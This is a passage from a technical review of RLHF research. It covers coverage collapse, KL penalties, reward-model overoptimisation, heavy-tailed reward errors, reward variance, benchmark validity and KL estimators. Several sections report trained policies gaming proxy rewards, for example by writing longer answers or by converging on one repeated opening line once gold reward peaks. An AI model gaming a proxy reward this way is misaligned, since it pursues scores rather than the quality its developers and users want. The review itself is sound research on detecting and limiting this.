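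Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%. A good answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%, and a hundred useless answers with zero reward share the rest. One step of size 1 has this effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 20.0% | 19.7% |
| Good answer | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| Useless answers together | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Average reward | 0.740 | 0.752 |

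Huang and colleagues construct a case where the average reward keeps rising while the best answer becomes less likely, until it has almost disappeared. They call this *coverage collapse*. The starting model gives a best answer with probability at least 1/6, but that probability falls to about $e^{-c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$, for some constant $c$, before the policy settles within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward. Training changes an answer's probability more slowly as the answer becomes less likely, so recovery takes exponentially many steps. By contrast, sampling a few answers from the starting model and keeping the best would solve the problem immediately.

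The proof uses exact gradients, a known reward and a separate parameter for every answer, so the collapse does not come from sampling noise, a flawed reward model or a network that is too small. A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent the collapse, because its weight $\beta$ has to be about as small as $\varepsilon$ to permit nearly maximal reward. A penalty that weak does not noticeably pull the policy back until the best answer is extremely rare.

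The remedy is to use a much stronger penalty and regularly replace the reference model with the latest policy, so that each round makes a small, safe improvement. If every round is solved accurately enough, the policy still gives the best answers at least half as often as the starting model did for most prompts. Huang and colleagues demonstrate both the collapse and the remedy on a constructed problem, so it is still unclear how often language models lose good answers this way.

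Kim and colleagues warn against replacing the reference model after each round because, as with repeated self-labelling, $K$ rounds at the same $\beta$ amount to dividing $\beta$ by $K$, and eventually only the highest-scoring answers remain. They tested REBEL, an online method that replaces its reference model each round. Its length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. With a version that subtracts the reward already learned, the win rate was still rising in the fifth round, at 44.1%. These differences are small, but the theoretical point is sound. Huang and colleagues aim for the highest reward, while Kim and colleagues aim for the predicted optimum at the original $\beta$, which a developer gives up by repeatedly replacing the reference model.

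### Separating coverage from ease of judging

Most of the evidence on the gap between offline and online training fits two explanations, one based on coverage and the other on judging responses being easier than generating them, because the experiments changed both factors at once. Limited model capacity could add to the gap under either explanation. A better test would vary coverage and the relative difficulty of judging separately, using an existing reward model as the true reward so that people don't have to label the data.

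On full-length summaries, a researcher could sample new pairs from the current policy in every round and label them with the true reward. One policy would train directly on these pairs. A second would train on further samples of its own, labelled by a new reward model trained on the same pairs. Both policies would have good coverage, but only the second would benefit from a learned reward model. On two-word summaries, the researcher could instead leave some of the best answers out of the offline pairs, after checking that a reward model trained on the remaining pairs still ranks the missing answers correctly.

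| Experiment | Prediction if coverage causes the gap | Prediction if easier judging causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length summaries, with pairs from the current policy | The learned reward model adds little. | The learned reward model gives a clear advantage. |
| Two-word summaries, with good answers missing from the pairs | Online training does clearly better. | Online and offline training do about equally well. |

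The run with GPT-4o labels comes close to the full-length experiment because its offline pairs came from the starting policy. Its 2-point gap favours the coverage explanation, but this is one comparison at one model size, and the pairs stayed fixed as the policy changed.

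## The learned reward as a guide to quality

Online training uses a reward model to label answers that nobody has judged, so it helps only if the model's scores track the quality of the answers. Discussions of RLHF often merge two assumptions. One is that raising the learned reward also raises the true reward, as long as a KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. The other is that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy. These assumptions can fail separately. A reward model that ranks almost every benchmark pair correctly may still give high scores to a strange kind of answer that the policy starts producing only late in training. Policies may also learn slowly from a reward model that none of them exploits.

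### What the theory predicts for the true reward

The formula for the predicted optimum also determines what should happen to the true reward $r^*$ when the policy optimises a learned reward $r_\phi$. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the optimum for $r_\phi$ at penalty strength $\beta$. Differentiating its average true reward with respect to $1/\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(r^*, r_\phi).$$

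Weakening the penalty therefore raises the true reward exactly as long as the two rewards have a positive covariance among the policy's own answers.

Suppose the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution over the reference model's answers, with correlation $\rho$. The covariance is then the same at every $\beta$, and a policy at KL distance $K$ from the reference model gains

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*] = \rho\,\sigma^*\sqrt{2K},$$

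where $\sigma^*$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. A mediocre reward model with $\rho = 0.5$ would deliver half the possible improvement, but optimising it harder would never do damage. If the true reward does fall, the correlation has broken down among answers that the reference model rarely gives.

### Experiments with a gold reward

Tracing this curve with human judges would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a large *gold* reward model, whose score they treated as the true reward. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train a smaller *proxy* reward model, then optimised the policy against the proxy. Because both models can score any answer, the researchers could measure how the two scores diverge during optimisation.

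Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, at a KL distance of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (here just coefficients, not the penalty strength), these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

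| | Best-of-$n$ | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ |
| Value of $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, or 10 nats, and the curve still fitted. They point out that the PPO curve cannot be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

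Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. For PPO, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $\beta$ shrank steadily as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no higher gold score than one.

The fall in gold reward after the peak rules out the simplest account of reward error, in which the proxy is the gold reward plus independent normal noise. Gao and colleagues show that the gold reward would then keep rising with the proxy score. They think the fall comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training pairs, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

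The KL penalty did not prevent the fall in the way the theory suggests. At a given KL distance, policies trained with the penalty reached a higher proxy reward, so they were better solutions to the RLHF objective, but their gold reward was no higher. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty protects developers who already know roughly the KL distance at which gold reward peaks.

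The labels always favoured the answer that the gold model scored higher, so they had none of the noise or disagreement found in human labels. The proxies also came from the same GPT-3 family as the gold model, so they may have shared some of its mistakes. The design counts an answer as good even when the gold model is wrong to score it highly.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results also get worse when the policy moves too far from the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a variant whose loss is zero once a pair reaches a fixed margin), each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those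 in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL distance and then fell. Under weak penalties, the policies often performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the least affected method. Adding a length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so the policies were not only exploiting a preference for long summaries.

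Gao and colleagues' PPO curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-$n$ curve, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well, so the result is not strong evidence for the logarithm in the PPO curve. The data support a win rate that rises and then falls as $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ grows, but they do not settle the curve's exact shape. No curve of this kind can hold at very large KL, because a win rate cannot fall below zero.

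The meaning of "over-optimisation" is less clear for DPO, because every policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward and there is no independent score to push too high. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the loss does not constrain answers outside the preference pairs, which is the coverage problem again. Consistent with this, they found no clear relationship between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate among models of the same size.

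### Why the tails of the error matter

A KL penalty discourages rare answers, but how much protection this gives depends on how quickly scores become rarer as they rise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a reward *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. They prove that with such a reward, the policy can reach any average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

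The policy does this by copying the reference model nearly all the time and occasionally giving an answer with a very high score. Suppose it gives answers that score above $t$ with probability $1/t$, which raises its average reward by at least 1. The table shows the KL divergence from the reference model, in nats, when rewards follow a standard normal distribution and when the chance of a reward exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$.

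| Threshold $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | Cost with normal rewards | Cost with heavy-tailed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5.0 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.01 |

When rewards are normally distributed, the policy gains much more by improving all its answers a little than by favouring rare, extreme ones, since shifting the whole distribution up by 1 adds only 0.5 nats of KL divergence from the reference model. When rewards are heavy-tailed, the policy gains the most reward per nat by making the rarest, highest-scoring answers more likely. If those scores are errors, the learned reward becomes very large while the true reward stays at the reference model's level.

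The predicted optimum does not exist in this case, because $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model, is infinite for every $\beta$. A real model has finitely many answers of limited length, so $Z$ is finite and "heavy-tailed" describes only the range of scores that training can reach. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not think training would necessarily find them, and a bounded reward rules them out.

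Thin tails do not make the penalty sufficient, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward can grow without limit if it is itself unbounded and the errors are thin-tailed *and independent of it*. An average error of zero at every level of quality is not enough. In their counterexample, only answers of middling quality have noisy scores, and the true reward of the top-scoring answers stops growing. (They give its limit as 0, though it works out at 1.)

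Moving the noise to poor answers produces a full hump. Let the true reward be standard normal and the scores exact, except that answers with a true reward between −2 and −1 get normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Keeping only answers that score above a threshold then gives:

| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

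Excellent answers become rare faster than bad answers that score well by luck. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though reward models appear to have thin tails.

Their own measurements covered two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens, but Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would take 13 nats for an extra 0.02 of reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that common open reward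 models look thin-tailed on familiar prompts. Its experiments on other penalties had to use artificially heavy-tailed rewards.

This evidence covers only part of the range that matters. A sample of 16,000 answers can cover only answers as rare as about one in 16,000. A policy can reach answers that rare at a distance of under 10 nats, far less than the distances at which Song and colleagues' DPO policies ended. The measurements also describe the tails of the scores, which may differ from the tails of the errors.

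### Larger models in 2026

A replication with a 70-billion-parameter gold model supports the early rise with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and adds a limit set by the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that true rewards are independent normal draws. With $M$ comparisons, and a share $p$ of all answers relevant to any one prompt, they prove that the gain cannot exceed

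$$\sigma^*\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit is the earlier formula with the correlation set to 1. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt, and the best of $n$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma^*\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. Doubling a gain that is limited by data would require raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

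They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. Reweighting the stored answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, which approximates the predicted optimum without training a policy, gave nearly the same figures. The fits were slightly looser when a third of the labels were wrong.

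The results clearly show that extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. Aouad and colleagues also increased $M$ by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so a wider range of prompts may account for some of the improvement. Their theory does not explain the fall after the peak, because its ideal proxy is the best estimate of the true reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the true reward on average.

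*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* does train policies, using online DPO on creative writing. Its gold model has 32 billion parameters, and its proxies are language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that compare two stories and pick the better one. Larger proxies again led to higher gold ratings, which are Elo scores computed from pairwise wins, even when the proxy was bigger than the policy. In many runs, the gold rating also fell after peaking. But weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so the stronger penalties had kept the policies from getting close to a peak.

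The hump and the benefit of larger reward models therefore also appear in newer models. The exact PPO curve is less certain because neither 2026 study refits it. Gao and colleagues found that policies of different sizes peak at almost the same KL distance, but they tested only two sizes. Although the largest policy in the newer study declined early, this does not settle whether the finding holds, because steps do not measure KL distance and the study's KL records are too heavily processed to use instead.

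The study also shows how a gold reward can mislead. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line.

### Accuracy and the spread of rewards

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, so the most accurate model may not train the best policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that policy-gradient training also needs *reward variance*, meaning that the reward model must give clearly different scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

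The reason lies in the REINFORCE update from the coverage-collapse example, which changes each answer's score in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r_\phi(y) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The squared length of the whole update is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r_\phi(y)-\bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r_\phi(y)-\bar r\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_\pi(r_\phi).$$

If likely answers all get nearly the same reward, training hardly changes the policy, even if the reward model ranks those answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove for general language models that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of these rewards to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They also construct a reward model that is almost completely inaccurate but trains a policy quickly,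 because it gives a high score to one good answer and low scores to everything else.

To test this, they used ArmoRM as the true reward and trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy. The models differed in how many training pairs came from the policy itself and how many from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward was the true reward with the gaps between its scores compressed but their order unchanged. All the rewards were on a common scale.

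| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
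| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward. Longer training reversed this, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two.

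The negative correlation with accuracy is weak evidence because it comes from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be both perfectly accurate and nearly flat. But the value of combining the two measures fits the theory. When the KL penalty is strong, the gain in true reward is about $\mathrm{Cov}(r^*, r_\phi)/\beta$, and the covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations. At a fixed KL distance, the spread of the learned reward cancels, so the gain depends on the reward model only through the correlation. This fits the researchers' finding that accurate reward models usually achieved a given true reward at a smaller KL distance.

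The covariance does not explain why a learned model beat the true reward. If rewards were jointly normal, 66% accuracy would mean a correlation of about 0.48, which is too low for the learned model's greater spread to compensate. The formula describes the optimum rather than the speed of training, so the larger gaps between rewards probably helped the optimiser in some other way. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which should remove part of the disadvantage of a reward model whose scores vary little.

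Variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for every policy. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance every time and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward.

Some of a reward model's errors may even improve the trained policy. In the coverage-collapse example, a common, fairly good answer drew probability away from a rarer, better one. A reward model that wrongly scored the common answer at 0 would be less accurate, but the better answer's probability would rise. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures of accuracy that give less weight to harmless errors, and finds that they usually predict the trained policy's performance better, though sometimes still weakly.

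In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the more accurate type of proxy reward model usually trained the worse policy. Proxies that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than proxies that answered directly, but the direct proxies produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning proxy also trained a better policy at an intermediate checkpoint, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

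Like the direct proxies, the gold model answers directly, so it may share their preferences. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and chose the direct proxy's policy 42 times. The results are therefore good evidence of a reversal in that gold model's scores, but not in the quality of the writing.

### Reward benchmarks as predictors

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score, which is useful only if the score predicts the result of training. *RewardBench 2* tests this for two uses. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. The relationship was much weaker with PPO. Seventeen reward models were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, which started at 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Policies trained with very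 low-scoring reward models did worse, but suitable reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy to about 60.3, the level of a comparable DPO model.

The exceptions were reward models built from a different version of the base model than the policy, or trained on different prompts. Some of these had top benchmark scores but trained clearly worse policies. This fits Razin and colleagues' argument that how useful a reward model is depends on the policy it trains.

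Best-of-16 is also a much easier test than PPO, which can lead the policy to produce answers that no benchmark contains. In best-of-16, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, and the selection moves only 1.8 nats from the original policy.

Other studies also find that general benchmarks predict training results poorly:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and the policies they train.
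- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models with GRPO. A multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in results, and the study's own cultural benchmark more than 60%.
- *R-Align* (2026) found correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy and results after RLHF. On one dataset, a score that also checks the reward model's reasons reached 0.95, against 0.37 for accuracy.
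- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores predict the results of best-of-$n$ and PPO better than other benchmarks do.

Part of the weakness is statistical, because the reward models in *R-Align* were all between 73% and 76% accurate on that dataset, and differences that small could hardly predict anything. The better predictors were also tested by the teams that proposed them, and a benchmark on cultural questions has an advantage in predicting performance on cultural tasks.

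How a reward model fails when a policy is trained against it may matter more than its average accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes in RLHF. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer lengths stayed much more stable and the policy did better on Arena-Hard after a correction for style. A higher RewardBench score did not reliably mean a better policy. A developer can check for this kind of failure with a short training run, watching whether length or any other simple feature rises with the reward.

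## What measurements on trained models cannot settle

Most tests of the theory need a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as the true reward, the share of people who prefer an answer, or the policy's distance from the reference model. Researchers estimate these quantities or use proxies. More data reduces some of the resulting uncertainty, but some would remain even with unlimited data.

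### Different rewards, same policy

As the derivation showed, comparisons cannot detect an extra amount $f(x)$ in the reward that depends only on the prompt. The predicted optimum doesn't change either, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the partition function:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+f(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+f(x))/\beta}} = \frac{e^{f(x)/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{f(x)/\beta}\,Z(x)} = \pi^*(y\mid x).$$

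In the three-answer example, rewards of 100, 101 and 102 lead to the same labels and the same policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so no measurement on the policy can distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues call two such rewards equivalent.

Under the general rule in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), this ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Training a policy on the same prompts meets this condition, but a filter that rejects any answer scoring below 50 does not, because it would accept all three answers under one version of the reward and none under the other.

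Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one answer determines the rewards of the rest. This holds only if comparisons link the answers. If labellers compared only A with B and C with D, the reward gap between A and C could be anything. Yang and colleagues therefore assume linked comparisons for every prompt when they extend their results from pairs to whole policies. A dataset with one pair per prompt determines at most one reward gap per prompt.

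Even unlimited comparisons of whole answers would not determine the rewards of individual tokens. For example, adding 1 to the reward of "Dear" and subtracting 1 from whatever token follows it leaves every answer's total the same. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that accumulate step by step.

The problem would be worse if labellers always picked the better answer, because their labels would then reveal only the order of the answers. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would fit the labels as well as 0, 1 and 4, although the predicted optima differ greatly. Skalse and colleagues point out that the sizes of the gaps between rewards can be inferred from the labellers' noise, but only if that noise has the assumed logistic form.

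### Errors in a stand-in reward

A researcher who wants to compare a policy with the true reward has to use another model's scores instead. Those scores have their own errors and their own units, and the units may explain the 45.5% violation rate that Yang and colleagues reported.

Even random errors in a stand-in for the true reward can make an optimal policy look undertrained. Suppose a policy has reached the predicted optimum for the true reward at $\beta = 0.1$, so its log-ratio to the reference model rises by 10 for each unit of reward. Suppose also that the stand-in's scores equal the true reward plus independent noise with a quarter of the true reward's variance. A line fitted to the log-ratios against these scores then has an expected slope of $10/1.25 = 8$, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that training had stopped 20% short of the optimum. Doubling every score as well would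 halve the expected slope to 4.

A test of an RLHF policy can avoid this problem if it checks only whether the policy reached its optimum, because the developer has the exact reward used in training. Experiments with a gold reward also avoid it by treating one model's scores as the truth, but their results are then about that model's preferences.

### How many labels a test needs

Suppose $n$ labellers, drawn independently, judge the same pair and a share $p$ of the population prefers the first answer. The observed share has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Setting that margin to 5 percentage points gives

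$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{0.05^2}, \qquad\text{which at } p = 0.5 \text{ is } \frac{3.84\times 0.25}{0.0025} \approx 384.2.$$

So a single pair needs 385 labels. An even split is the worst case for estimating a probability, but the theory depends on the reward gap, which is the log-odds. Its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, so lopsided pairs need more labels:

| True share | Labels for the share, within 5 points | Labels for the reward gap, within 0.2 |
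|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 385 |
| 80% | 246 | 601 |
| 95% | 73 | 2,022 |

Most preference datasets have one label per pair of responses. AlpacaFarm has four, which would estimate the share of people who prefer one response with a 95% margin of error of about 49 percentage points if people were evenly split. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take 385 labels per pair, so a budget of 100,000 labels would cover 259 pairs.

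A well-chosen test can use fewer labels. In the earlier example with two majorities of 73%, the Bradley-Terry model predicts 88% for the outer pair. If the true figure is 75%, about 150 labels on each of the three pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the violation. Detecting a violation half as large on the log-odds scale would take roughly four times as many. AI labellers make this many labels affordable, but the test then measures the AI's preferences instead of people's.

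### Estimating KL divergence

Like the partition function, the KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer, so researchers estimate it from samples. For an answer sampled from the policy, let $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$. Three estimators are common:

$$K_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac12(\log\rho)^2, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

The table applies them to the predicted optimum of the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, where the true divergence is 0.323 nats.

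| Estimator | If the sample is A | If it is B | If it is C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 | 0.323 | 0.765 |
| $K_2$ | 0.528 | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.345 | 0.222 |
| $K_3$ | 0.766 | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.323 | 0.257 |

$K_1$ is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the divergence never is. $K_2$ is less noisy but biased, here by 7%. $K_3$ seems to have the advantages of both. It is unbiased because $\rho$ averages 1 over the policy's answers, and it is never negative.

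$K_3$ becomes unreliable when the policy almost never gives an answer that the reference model often gives. Suppose the reference model gives an answer one time in ten and the policy gives it one time in a million. Then $\rho$ is 100,000, and this answer contributes 0.1 to the average of $K_3$. A sample of 4,000 answers will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be about 0.1 too low. If the sample includes it, the estimate will be about 25 too high.

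Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found this kind of instability in a real model. They used DPO to make GPT-2 write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The divergence averaged 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the average over all the prompts had a standard deviation of 0.16 for $K_1$ and 2.54 for $K_3$. $K_3$'s average was also too low, at 6.28. $K_3$'s large values came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily but the tuned model rarely wrote. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, but samples that missed the rarest reviews would have the same effect.

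They fix this by computing the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, instead of using only the token the policy sampled. This estimate is unbiased, never negative and at least as precise as $K_1$. It reduced the standard deviation to 0.11 with little extra computation, since both models compute those distributions anyway.

Even $K_3$ is biased unless the scored tokens are sampled from the model itself, as PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* explains. If the answers in the example came from the reference model, $K_3$ would average 0.453, while the divergence is 0.323 in one direction and 0.327 in the other. A researcher who applies $K_3$ to the stored answers in a preference dataset is therefore not measuring how far the policy has moved.

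### Correct estimates with wrong gradients

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and a correct estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. The policy's parameters affect the divergence in two ways, by changing which answers the policy samples and by changing the log-ratio of each answer. Software that differentiates an estimate on fixed samples accounts only for the change in log-ratios.

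For $K_1$, what remains is zero on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A developer who adds $K_1$ directly to the loss therefore gets noise instead of a penalty, whatever the value of $\beta$. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating $K_3$ gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, while differentiating the biased $K_2$ gives the correct gradient. In the paper's simulation, a policy trained with $K_3$ in the loss converged to the optimum for the reversed penalty. This supports GX-Chen and colleagues' suspicion about some versions of GRPO.

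In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the consequences by training Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems. They either added the estimate to the loss or subtracted it from the reward, making it part of the score.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
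| $K_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Collapsed partly or completely |
| $K_3$ in the loss | Reversed divergence for each token | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, the correct one produced better models. At $\beta = 0.05$, its relative gains over the other version were 6% on maths and 19% on college science for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. The correct gradient may not explain the whole improvement, because weaker penalties gave better results in both versions and the same $\beta$ may not restrain the policy equally in each.

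Large training runs often update the policy on answers that an older policy generated. None of the four versions is then exactly correct, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the gradient of $K_2$ becomes biased too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open model, multiplies $K_3$ by the ratio of the current policy's token probability to the older one's. This corrects the gradient for each token given the text before it, but ignores how the token affects later text.

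A policy trained with $K_1$ in the loss has no KL penalty, even if the developers report $\beta = 0.1$. Comparing it with the formula for the predicted optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would detect a programming error rather than test the theory. The reported objective isn't enough to rule out this error, so the researcher needs the training code.

### Changing the judge

Win rates depend on the judge as well as the policy. In their main results, Yang and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 26.57% for CPO on AlpacaEval 2. After OpenAI withdrew the judge they had used, they switched to GPT-4.1 and reported 33.97% for CPO with the same margin setting. The 7.4-point difference is about five times CPO's original 1.5-point lead over DPO.

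The judge may not explain the whole difference. The average answer length also fell from 1,879 to 1,702, so the two judges did not score the same set of answers. The win rate without length control rose by only 3.2 points. Scoring one saved set of answers with both judges would isolate the judge's effect. Yang and colleagues do not report a new score for DPO from the undamaged starting model, so we can't tell whether CPO still led after the change.

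A judge's errors can distort the measured win rate. Suppose people would prefer a policy's answers 30% of the time, and the judge's errors are random. The measured win rate would be 34% if the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, and 38% if it agrees 80% of the time. Random errors of this kind shrink the differences between methods but keep their order. If the judge is instead biased towards a style that one method produces more often, the order can change too.

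Some benchmarks, such as IFEval, need no judge. In IFEval, a program checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. CPO scored 35.1% on the strict measure and DPO scored 34.0%. The benchmark has about 500 prompts, so CPO's lead is five or six prompts and could easily be chance.

### Small models and missing probabilities

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The original DPO experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues say that their method still needs testing on larger models. Some recent studies use larger models, but not always for the part being tested. In the 2026 replication by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold rewards, while the proxies had at most 4 billion parameters.

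Larger models may come closer to meeting the assumption that the network can represent the optimum, but model size doesn't change how many labels each pair has or whether people's preferences contain cycles. Longer answers also make some measurements harder. If the current policy makes each token 0.1% more likely than an older policy did, a 10,000-token answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and corrections based on the ratio of the two probabilities become very noisy.

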